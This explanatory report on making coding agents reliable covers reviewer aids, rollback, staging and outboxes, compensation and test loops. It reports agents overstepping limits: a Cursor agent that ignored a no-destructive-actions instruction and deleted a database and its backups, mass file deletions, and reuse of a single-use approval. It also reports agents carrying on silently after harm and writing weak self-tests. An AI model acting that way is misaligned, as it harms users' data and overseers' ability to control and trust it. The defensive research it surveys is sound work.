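Some interfaces include interruptions, which designers call *cognitive forcing functions*, meant to keep people from automatically accepting the AI's answers. In a common version, people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. These interruptions come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such interventions on 199 people. The interventions reduced over-reliance where explanations had not, but they didn't eliminate it. People who generally enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Participants gave the most effective versions the worst ratings, so a company that chooses its review tool by user satisfaction may well reject the most effective one.

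The experiment didn't involve reviewing an agent's code. Jarmak suggests versions of the method for code review, such as asking the reviewer to name the failure she expects before she sees the test results, but gives no measurements of how well they work. The idea suits the invoicing job. Before opening the diff, the owner could write down the last day for a refund on an invoice issued on 1 March and paid on 20 March. She would write 19 April, and the agent's program would give 31 March.

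### Asking about a test that could fail

Another approach has the software find the revealing case. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a tool called TiCoder that starts by producing several versions of the requested function, along with a set of possible tests. It runs every test on every version and looks for tests on which the versions disagree. For each test it calculates

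score = min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures)

A test scores 1 if half of the versions pass it, and 0 if they all pass or all fail. TiCoder shows the user the highest-scoring test and asks whether the result is what she wants. It then discards the versions that conflict with her answer and can repeat the process with another test. For example, if she asks for the elements that two lists share, it may ask whether a number that occurs twice in both lists should appear twice in the result.

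*Intent Formalization* (2026), a later account of the TiCoder work, reports that 15 programmers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with the tool as without it. They also found the task less mentally demanding. This is the most promising result among these aids, but it comes from very few people and from small functions whose correct output is easy to state.

For the invoicing program, TiCoder might ask whether a customer who paid on 20 March can have a refund on 10 April. The owner would answer yes, and the tool would discard every version that counts from the issue date. But it would ask only if at least one version counted from the payment date, because if they all counted from the issue date, they would give the same result on every test.

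### Explanations and planted mistakes

Explanations are much easier to add, but they have a weaker record. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well 86 programmers could judge AI-written *assertions*, short lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. They showed each programmer ten functions, each with one assertion, and asked whether the assertion was right.

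Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both. Treating these as a false-alarm rate of 26% and a catch rate of 49% gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.6. Explanations in plain English made no difference overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgements than good ones, but raised confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25 on the study's scale. Agents normally explain their work, so reviewers should probably check the explanation too.

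Researchers can plant mistakes to test whether people are paying attention. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested code one line at a time and was occasionally wrong on purpose. Students who accepted suggestions more often by pressing tab also accepted more of the planted mistakes, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Some of this correlation is automatic, since anyone who accepts every suggestion accepts the mistakes too. The study didn't test whether the planted mistakes made students more careful, and students who rejected more of them didn't do noticeably better on the programming task.

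A company could plant defects in the same way to measure what share of them its reviewers catch, provided it removed the defects before merging. Yu and colleagues propose gentler steps, such as rotating reviewers and inspecting long runs of approvals by one person, but didn't test them.

### What closer review costs

Few of these studies report how much time their aid takes. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) tested an "Explanation Gate" on novice programmers and found that it added a median of 14.2 minutes. Their finished programs scored 89.1% for how well they worked, against 92.4% for novices with unrestricted AI. The extra time therefore did not immediately improve the programs, though the gate was also meant to help novices learn to correct the code later.

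Adding a step without allowing time for it could also backfire. Jarmak cites a study of pathologists in which time pressure made automation-bias errors more severe, but not more frequent. This may not hold for code review, but a reviewer with 20 pull requests to clear by five o'clock will probably answer a forcing question without much thought.

The rule for deciding when an agent should ask also applies here. Suppose a careful check takes five extra minutes, one change in ten has a silent defect, and the check finds half of the defects that the reviewer would otherwise miss. On average, 20 checks take 100 minutes and find one defect. That is too long to spend finding a misspelt label on an invoice, but worth spending to find a wrong refund deadline that would turn customers away for months.

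## What can rollback undo, and what can it not?

If the wrong refund date gets past the plan, the tests and the final review, the owner may not learn of it until an angry customer complains a month later. If the agent saved its work at every step, she may have hundreds of earlier versions to return to, but whether they help depends on what they contain.

### What a checkpoint can contain

The simplest checkpoint is a copy of some files. A version control system such as Git keeps a history of the files a developer tells it to track, and many coding tools also copy a file before the agent edits it. Other systems save the agent's conversation and plan, the memory of running programs, or a whole *sandbox*, an isolated environment where the agent works.

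Assume that the owner's agent works on her own computer and that the customer database is on a remote server:

| What the system saves | What a restore brings back | What it leaves as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Files tracked by Git | The program, tests and policy as she last recorded them | Untracked files, the database, sent emails |
| Copies made before each edit | Files as they were before the agent's editing tool changed them | Often, files that a shell command changed; the database; sent emails |
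| Conversation and plan | What the agent knew at an earlier point | All files, the database, sent emails |
| Running programs | A local server or script partway through its work | The database, sent emails |
| Whole sandbox | All of the above, plus any test database inside it | The live database, sent emails |

None of these removes the wrong deadlines from the live database. The database may have its own backups, but restoring one from before the migration would also erase every invoice and payment recorded since. The owner would do better to correct the formula and run a second migration.

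Git also covers less than many users assume. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that it misses files outside the project and files the developer has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. The study examined public reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, and 42% of those with a known extent involved harm outside the project. Where the researchers could tell whether users got their data back, recovery was easy in 31% of cases, took substantial effort in 29%, and was partly or wholly impossible in 40%. People are more likely to post about a painful loss than a trivial one, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

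### Restoring the files and the conversation together

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint of the agent's conversation and working folder each time the agent calls the model. An agent that gets stuck can list earlier checkpoints, choose one, and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and conversation to that checkpoint and adds the note. It takes the results of earlier steps from a log instead of running them again, so an email sent before the checkpoint doesn't go out twice.

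The note gives the agent a reason to act differently. Claude estimates that a restore without a note would have been enough in only 35 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs.

The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering jobs, each with 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order. The agent couldn't see the full checklist. Whenever it submitted its work, a program described the first requirement it had failed, and the run ended after five consecutive failures on the same one. These are the average shares of jobs completed over three runs:

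| What happened after a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The agent continued from where it was | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| The agent started again, with notes on its failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| The agent continued, and a second model blocked unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| The agent could rewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Rewinding did best with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, although its lead over starting again could be due to chance for GPT-5.4 mini. Reviews by a small second model nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate, perhaps by blocking actions that the task required.

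Going back partway can work better than continuing or starting again. In one job, the agent had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue a set of images, leaving six deliberately broken files unchanged. The cataloguing program overwrote those files if it ran with the wrong setting. The agent that continued after making this mistake tried to recreate the files, but their contents didn't match the originals. The agent that started again got the files back each time but lost its finished repairs, and it failed in all 26 new attempts. The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake, went back to just before the cataloguing step, kept its repairs and met all ten requirements.

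Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time. With GPT-5.4, success fell from 87.8% to 65.9% when AgentRewind restored only the files, to 43.9% when it restored only the conversation, and to 51.2% without the note. The last two are below the 62.2% for an agent that never rewinds. An agent with an old conversation and new files is wrong about the state of its project, so a product that lets users restore either one alone should make the mismatch obvious.

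In another test, the researchers took 50 failed runs and let the agent try again from the same state. It completed 15 of them when it could rewind and 4 when it couldn't.

The gains may be smaller on other jobs, because the team built these 82 itself and many involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, such as dropping a database column. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent completed 74 with AgentRewind, 70 by continuing and 63 by starting again. In the main test, the agent also received automated feedback on when its work was wrong and roughly why. The owner of the invoicing program has no such check for the refund date.

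### Why a resumed agent may pay twice

Restoring a conversation also removes the agent's memory of anything it did after the checkpoint. If it made a payment in that time, it may make the payment again.

Payment services normally guard against duplicate payments with a *request ID*. If a connection fails and a program sends the same request again with the same ID, the service returns the first result without taking more money. A conventional program can store the ID and reuse it, but a restored agent writes the whole request again and may invent a new ID. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends $500 to Bob and then crashes while confirming the receipt. The software restores the agent to just before the transfer, the agent sends $500 again under a new ID, and the bank records two valid payments. Turning off the model's deliberate randomness doesn't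 reliably prevent this, because tiny rounding differences can still change its output.

Researchers tested rollback with Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs restored from a checkpoint, and in none of the ten runs without a restore. The test is small and the checkpoint was in the worst possible place, so it doesn't show how often duplicates occur in practice. But the researchers also found reports of repeated actions or related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, none of which guarantees that an external action happens exactly once.

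A restore can also make a used permission usable again. In another test, an agent used a single-use approval to delete one customer's data and was then restored to the moment before the deletion. When the service checked only that the approval was genuine, the agent could use it again to delete a different customer's data, and this worked in both attempts. When the service kept a list of used approvals, it refused the reused approval every time.

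### Holding changes back

A change is easiest to undo before it takes effect. With *staging*, the agent works on what looks like the real files, but its changes go into a separate area until someone accepts them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, a file system that stages every file change an agent makes, inside or outside the project. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed and lets it undo those changes.

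The team tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Ordinary Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. It accepted the changes in the remaining three, including one where a deployment script deleted the source folder and Claude Code took this for normal behaviour.

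Those three mistakes were still only staged, so a user could have rejected them. But no real users took part, and someone skimming a long list of changes might accept the deletion. YoloFS also reduced interruptions on 112 simple file tasks, where Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, with almost the same success rate (99% against 98%).

File staging doesn't help with emails or payments. For these, software can use an *outbox*, a holding area for outgoing actions. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, combine an outbox with staging to make each job a *transaction*, a group of changes that the system accepts or rejects as a whole:

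1. **Prepare:** Cordon makes file changes in a separate copy and puts outgoing messages in the outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce each change.
2. **Validate:** It checks the whole job against a set of rules. One rule forbids sending out anything derived from a secret, even if the agent has reworded it, and another limits how many files a job may delete.
3. **Commit or abort:** If the job passes, Cordon moves the files into place and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

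The researchers gave an agent 45 jobs that would break one of these rules. Without protection, the harmful effect went through in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as checks on single actions, stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues wrote both the jobs and the rules, so Cordon's perfect score isn't surprising. The comparison still shows how much a reviewer can miss by judging one action at a time. But Cordon would probably let the invoicing job through, since using the wrong date reveals no secret and deletes nothing.

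Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, tested the outbox idea more directly. Their system carries out reversible actions immediately and holds irreversible ones until the job is complete. They ran 500 trials in which the job failed or was no longer valid, so that its email should never have gone out:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
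| Send, then try to compensate | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Hold the email until the job is complete (Atomix) | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly classed as reversible | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid jobs, so Atomix's zero score didn't come from blocking every email. Two older methods also scored zero once the researchers set them up to hold emails, so holding emails seems to matter more than the rest of Atomix's design. The last row shows how much the result depends on how the developer classifies each tool.

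Holding actions back has drawbacks. The system tells the agent only that its email is queued, so the agent can't continue with a task that depends on the customer's reply. If a job ends with two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues say that software outside the services involved can't prevent this.

### Compensating for what has already happened

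Once an effect has reached the outside world, it can only be counteracted by a new action, called a *compensating action*. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. The paper's system logs every tool call. After a failure, it retries if the problem seems temporary, then looks for another way to do the same thing. If that fails too, it cancels the hotel and then the flight, working backwards through the log because later actions may depend on earlier ones.

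RAC needs information on which tool reverses which, and where to find details such as the booking reference. Tool makers or developers can supply these pairs, and otherwise RAC uses a model to find them. On complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5 times as efficient in time and tokens as leaving recovery to a model, and eight or more times as efficient in some cases.

If RAC finds no tool to reverse an action, however, it treats the action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification that may need more work. It could easily go wrong, because irreversible actions are the most likely to lack a reversing tool. Most emails can't be unsent, for example, so RAC could treat a mass mailing as having no side effects.

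In the invoicing job, the owner could compensate by running a second migration, sending a correction to everyone who received the wrong deadline, and refunding those the firm turned away. These steps may satisfy most customers, but they won't bring back one who has already gone to a competitor.

### Keeping a record outside the checkpoint

To avoid repeating an external effect, a restored agent needs a record of its actions that the restore can't erase. In *ACRFence*, Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible call and, after a restore, having a second model compare each new request with the log. If the agent requests the same payment under a new ID, the system returns the old result without paying again. If the recipient has changed, the system blocks the request until someone confirms that this is a new course of action. The researchers haven't tested the design, and the second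 model could make mistakes.

A plain list of past actions isn't enough to roll an agent back safely. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The school approves the purchase, and the agent authorises payment to one supplier, then restores an earlier checkpoint to consider another. Unless the system records that both orders are for the same laptop, it may request a second approval or pay both suppliers. The paper proves that two records with identical calls and approvals can require opposite decisions if they differ in which call belongs to which purchase.

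*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services accept an identifier for the agent's task and, on request, reverse everything done under it. This could make rollback easier when, for example, an agent rents too many cloud servers by mistake. It is still only a proposal, and it couldn't undo the effect of an email that a customer has already read.

### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means losing more work after a crash. In 1974, John W. Young published a simple approximation for the best interval. If each save takes time C, crashes occur every M on average, and the system saves at intervals of T, the share of time lost is roughly

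C/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost in crashes, since a crash destroys half an interval's work on average. The total is smallest when

T = √(2CM)

If a save takes 5 seconds and the system crashes every 2 hours (7,200 seconds) on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 5 × 7,200) ≈ 268 seconds, or about 4.5 minutes. Saving and lost work then take up about 3.7% of the time. Saving every minute would raise this to 8.8%, and saving every half hour to 12.8%.

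The formula matters most when saves are slow, as they may be for a large sandbox with many running programs. Copying a few changed text files takes so little time that an agent can save at every step, as AgentRewind does.

### When nobody notices the mistake

Young's formula assumes that someone or something notices the failure immediately. That is reasonable for a crash but not for a silent defect. If nobody notices a mistake until a time D after it happened, returning to a clean checkpoint discards all the work since then, and the share of time lost becomes roughly

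C/T + T/(2M) + D/M

The new term doesn't contain T, so saving more often can't reduce it. With a mistake every 2 hours and a delay of 30 minutes, the term adds 25 percentage points to the 3.7%. Halving the delay would therefore save far more work than any change to the checkpoints.

A long delay can also leave no clean checkpoint. A system that saves every 4.5 minutes and keeps the latest 100 checkpoints covers about seven and a half hours, so by the next day all of them contain the wrong refund date. Keeping some older copies would solve that, but the owner would still have to work out which one predates the mistake, and restoring it would lose a month of good work. She should almost certainly correct the date by hand instead.

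In the reports studied in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 83% of users whose awareness was known noticed the harm at once, 10% noticed later, and the rest were unaware. These figures overstate how often users notice harm, because people rarely report damage they haven't noticed. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

One response is to look for mistakes before each save. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that keeps the results of a step only if they pass validation. Among other signals, the agent checks whether the model becomes more confident in a decision when it sees the evidence gathered earlier. If a step fails, the agent discards both the files and its memory of the attempt, then tries again. The paper reports a 10.6% improvement over existing agents. Validation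 of this kind could catch a decision that the data don't support, but it would be less useful for the refund date, because nothing in the owner's files shows that she meant the payment date.

### Three deletions

Mass deletions are usually easier to notice than a wrong date, but rollback can still fail if the agent can reach the backups too.

In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the customer database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had been trying to fix a mismatch in its login credentials. A blog post, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), adds that the agent also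 deleted the backups. Crane first said that three months of reservations were gone, but the company recovered its data two days later, so a usable copy must have survived.

The agent reportedly ignored an instruction not to take destructive actions without permission. An enforced permission prompt would at least have made it wait for approval, although Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. Isolation would have been more dependable. If the agent had had no credentials that could delete the database, and the backups had been in a separate account, a careless approval would have done much less harm.

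The second case is less certain. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reported in September that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, but TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* calls the deletion alleged. On Windows, a small clean-up can reach this many files through a *junction*, a folder that links to another folder. A command meant to empty a temporary folder may follow the link and delete the original files.

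After a deletion like this, a developer can recover whatever is in a remote repository or a separate backup, but probably not recent work that exists only on that computer. Requiring approval might not prevent the deletion, because a prompt to delete a temporary folder looks harmless. Staging would show the user 48,000 pending deletions, which would be hard to overlook. A sandbox containing only copies of the project files would protect everything else on the computer.

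Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that also deleted a year of lecture notes. People who write documents are less likely than programmers to use version control, so they may have no earlier version to restore. For a job like renumbering pages, giving the agent a copy of the folder is enough, because the professor would lose only a few minutes if the agent deleted it.

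### Does easy undo make people check less?

Easy rollback plausibly makes people review edits less carefully, and sometimes it should, because a review prevents less harm when a bad edit is easy to undo. If the owner of a refund policy can reverse a bad edit with one click, she has little reason to check every detail before accepting it.

She risks applying the same habit to the migration or to an email, where the undo button can reverse much less. Some practitioners in Felder and colleagues' interviews gave easy undo as a reason for accepting plans they didn't fully understand, but ten interviews can't show how common this is or how many errors it lets through.

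None of the studies discussed here has tested whether being able to undo decisions affects how carefully people check. The evaluations of AgentRewind, YoloFS, Cordon and Atomix didn't measure how carefully people check, and the experiments by Anthropic and by Dissanayake and colleagues didn't compare people who could undo their decisions with people who couldn't.

Such a comparison would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give two groups the same agent and planted defects, with an undo button for only one group, then compare how many defects each group catches and how long it spends checking. Some tasks should include an email or a payment that the button can't reverse. If the group with the button also checked those irreversible actions less carefully, the interface would be giving people a false sense of safety.

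## How well do test loops stop an agent from breaking things?

Rollback helps only after someone or something has found a mistake. Automated tests can find some mistakes within seconds, while the agent is still working and can fix them. How much the tests help depends largely on where they come from and whether the agent runs the right ones.

### Tests and test-driven development

A *test* is a short program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A project's tests form its *test suite*. A test for the invoicing program might create an invoice issued on 1 March and paid on 20 March, request a refund on 10 April, and fail unless the program grants it.

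In *test-driven development*, programmers write a test for the next small piece of behaviour before they write the code. They run the test to confirm that it fails, because a test that passes before the code exists isn't testing that code. They then write just enough code to make it pass, and finally tidy the code, rerunning the tests to check that nothing broke.

Checking an agent's work takes two kinds of test. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail before the change and should pass after it, so they show whether the agent met the new request. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass before the change and should still pass after it, so they reveal regressions. In the invoicing job, the refund test is fail-to-pass and the existing test for tax totals is pass-to-pass. Both are needed because an agent could pass the refund test but break the tax totals, and an agent that changed nothing would pass every pass-to-pass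 test.

### The loop, step by step

Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, describe a loop that builds a web application one feature at a time:

1. The agent writes the code for the next feature.
2. The software around the agent runs that feature's test, along with the tests for every feature accepted so far.
3. If they all pass, the new test joins the regression suite and the agent starts on the next feature.
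4. If any fail, the agent receives a report of the failures and repairs the code, and the software runs the tests again.
5. After five unsuccessful rounds, the software abandons the feature and moves on.

The limit in step 5 matters because a test can be faulty, and then no correct repair will pass it. Many coding agents use a looser version of this loop, in which the model chooses which tests to run and when to stop.

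### How often agents break working code

Newer models tend to break less, but the improvement isn't steady. *TensorBench* (2026) measures the share of an agent's patches (sets of code changes) that break at least one existing test in a large programming framework. That share fell from 27.1% with Claude 4.6 to 16.1% with Claude 4.7. For three successive versions of Codex it was 28.1%, 36.7% and 23.6%, although each version solved more tasks than the one before.

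An agent is more likely to cause at least one regression over a longer period of maintenance. In *SWE-CI* (2026), most models caused no regressions in fewer than a quarter of cases.

Existing tests help agents repair what they break. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), new features often broke old ones, but the agents generally noticed and repaired the damage when a test covered the affected behaviour. But a large project may have thousands of tests, and running them all after every edit can take too long. An agent that runs only the tests nearest to its edit may miss damage elsewhere.

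### TDAD: a map of the tests at risk

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, tried to solve this by giving the agent a map from each source file to the tests that a change in it could break. Their tool reads the project's code and records which functions call each other, which files import each other, and which tests exercise which code. It then scores each test:

score = 0.7 × w + 0.3 × r

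Here w depends on the type of link between the test and the changed code, and r depends on how reliable that link is. A test that exercises the changed code directly scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0.97, and one linked only by an import scores about 0.49. The tool selects up to 50 tests. The agent is instructed to fix the bug, search the map for related tests, run them and repair any failures.

The main experiment used the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from popular Python projects. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model, in a compressed form that fits on consumer hardware. One version had ordinary instructions, another had instructions to work test-first, and a third had the test-first approach plus the map:

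| | Ordinary instructions | Test-first only | Test-first with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-to-pass tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Empty patches | 14 | 25 | 26 |

The map reduced the share of broken tests by 70%, but not the share of patches that broke something. With the map, the agent also solved two fewer tasks, and the number of tasks for which it submitted nothing rose by 12.

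The two measures disagree because a patch that breaks 322 tests counts 322 times in the first row and once in the second. Alonso and colleagues list five tasks with especially severe damage:

| Task | Ordinary instructions | Test-first only | Test-first with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astropy, 322 tests | 322 broken | 4 | 12 |
| Astropy, 80 tests | 80 | 80 | Empty patch |
| Django, 352 tests | 4 | 352 | Empty patch |
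| Django, 148 tests | Empty patch | 148 | Empty patch |
| Django, 103 tests | Empty patch | 103 | Empty patch |

These five tasks account for almost all the difference between the three versions. Without them, the share of broken tests is about 1.8% with ordinary instructions, 1.6% with test-first instructions and 1.7% with the map. In four of the five tasks, the agent with the map avoided damage by submitting nothing.

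Those tasks matter, because a patch that breaks every test is well worth preventing. Such a patch is also the easiest kind to catch, since running almost any of the tests would reveal it. But the results give little reason to think that the map made ordinary patches safer.

Alonso and colleagues attribute the empty patches to the agent's caution when the map showed a risk. This explanation is doubtful because the agent submitted almost as many empty patches when it had the test-first instructions but no map.

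They suggest that those instructions did harm because their length may have left a small model with less room for the code it needed to read, and because working test-first may have encouraged it to attempt larger fixes. They warn that more capable models may react differently. In a follow-up with a different small model and 25 tasks, the map raised the number solved from six to eight, and neither version broke any tests. Neither experiment included a test of statistical significance.

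### When the tester is wrong

A test loop can also do harm if it reports false failures. Liang and colleagues found this when they tried three kinds of loop on 20 web applications. Each test is a set of instructions for using the finished site, such as posting a product and checking that it appears on the home page. A model follows the instructions in a browser and decides whether the site passed.

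One loop handled a single feature at a time, as in the steps above. Another had the agent build the whole application before testing and repairing it, and in the third the agent decided when to test. These are the average scores out of 100 on human-written checks, with half marks for a partial pass:

| Model that wrote the code | Model that tested it | No loop | One feature at a time | Whole application | Agent decides |
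|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 | 75.0 | 79.8 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 84.4 |

The loops added between 15.5 and 23.7 points with Sonnet in both roles, but two of the three made the applications slightly worse when Qwen3.5 filled both. Qwen3.5 often tried to click on something the wrong way and then reported the failure as a fault in the application. In one case, the same clicking error used up all five rounds. The agent responded to these reports with unnecessary repairs, which sometimes broke working features.

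Replacing only the tester cut the share of tests that ended in a "fail" verdict from 56.2% to 21.3%, and the share of features the agent abandoned from 48.8% to 12.1%. Among the features that had passed and been added to the application, the share that later failed dropped from 47.6% to 14.7%.

In a separate check of the testing method on small sample applications, the tester correctly failed faulty applications in all 20 trials but wrongly failed working ones in 5 of 20 trials. Liang and colleagues call such false alarms "conservative but safe", which is too generous given what happened with Qwen3.5. A false alarm in a test loop causes another edit, which may introduce a real fault, whereas one from a permission prompt takes some of the user's time.

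The improvement from a better tester may be somewhat smaller than it appears in the table, because Sonnet 4.6 also judged the finished applications. After five rounds of feedback from Sonnet, an agent might score well partly because its work fits the way Sonnet judges. The loops also used the human-written checks that determined the final score. Agents without a loop could read those checks too, so the comparison is fair, but few users will give an agent such a complete description of what they want.

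More rounds of repair don't always help. When the model MiniMax-M3 built whole applications, its average score in the loop peaked in the third round, and 14 of the 20 applications got worse at some point. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the best version instead of the last, which requires saving a checkpoint after each round.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

If a project has no suitable tests, the agent can write its own. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined how six models from late 2025 wrote tests while working on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and created test files in only 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created test files in 97.6%.

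Different models have different strengths, so the researchers also changed the instructions and ran four of the models again:

| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Text read by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write test files | 317 | 304 | −49% |
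| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write test files | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant. Kimi's 13 lost tasks could still reflect a real drawback of writing fewer tests, since the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The models also didn't always follow the instructions, and they could run the project's existing tests under either set. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether testing helps in general, but the results suggest that writing new test files helped much less than one would expect from the number of tokens it used.

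One reason may be that many of these files weren't really tests. The files Claude Opus 4.5 wrote had, on average, about 20 commands per task that printed a value and only about five that checked one. Printing a value can help an agent understand the code, but it won't cause a failure when the value is wrong.

Passing the agent's own tests is also weak evidence that the work is finished. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of features that change over several stages, compares agents' own tests with tests hidden from the agents. The agents' own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new feature. The rate for all stages was 50.4%, so the agents' tests hardly helped to tell good work from bad.

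Passing existing tests is a better sign that a patch works if the agent picks the right tests. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), patches passed the hidden tests 72% of the time when the first test the agent passed was in the same file or module as the hidden ones. The rate was 60% when the agent had run other tests from the project or only a script of its own.

An agent's tests may be more valuable later, because they stay in the project and can catch regressions. But *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) found gaps even in the tests of an agent whose code was correct. When the researchers planted a fault in one of its programs, all the agent's tests still passed, while an independent verifier's tests failed. A later edit could introduce the same fault, and the agent's tests would not catch it.

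### Current models on twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models from 2026 on 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles every request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests check its work on each request, but the agent doesn't learn the results.

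On average, the agents finished 51% of chains with every hidden test passing. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 67%, while Claude Opus 4.8, released four months earlier, finished 39%. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke a previously passing test at some point in the chain.

Cuadron and Gupta examined 1,251 cases in which an agent broke such a test. In 1,111 of them (89%), the test covered something the agent had built for an earlier request. The agent no longer had the conversation from that request and had never seen the test. This is a strong argument for saving a test for every accepted request and running it after each later change, as in step 2 of the loop.

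They then added a simple outside check. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, and individual models gained between 1 and 22 points. When a repair succeeded, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. But more than half of the faulty requests remained faulty after the repair round, and the extra editing raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 points.

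Detailed feedback helps more than repeated feedback. With two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong. Further rounds soon stopped helping, and after eight, more than 40% of the faults remained.

False alarms did little damage in this experiment. When the researchers rejected one correct submission in ten at random, completion fell by at most two points, and about 98% of the needless repairs left the code working. The agents coped much better than those in the web-application study, possibly because they were stronger than Qwen3.5 and the false message contained no details that could lead them to change the wrong thing.

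Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, show that an agent's failures can carry over from one task to the next when nobody runs the earlier tests. They gave agents sequences of three maintenance tasks and compared those that built on their own earlier changes with those that built on the developers' changes. In two-thirds of the later tasks, the agent's own code was already failing tests from earlier tasks. Only 1.9% of those tasks ended with all tests passing, compared with 23.7% when the agent did the same tasks on the developers' code.

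Part of this gap is unavoidable, because an inherited failure counts against the agent even if it does the new task perfectly. But the agents also solved the new task 7.6 points less often. Where their earlier code passed all its tests, they did about as well as on the developers' code (56.6% against 54.3%). The models were relatively cheap, but the finding agrees with that of Cuadron and Gupta. Agents can build on their own code as long as something catches the faults before the next task.

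### When the original program is the test

An ordinary test checks a few chosen inputs, so it can miss mistakes on the others. Programmers who rebuild the lost source code of old video games have a much stronger check. As TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains, they try to write code that compiles into a byte-for-byte copy of the original file. If the bytes match, the rebuilt function behaves like the original on every possible input. An agent can repeat this comparison for hours without a person checking its work.

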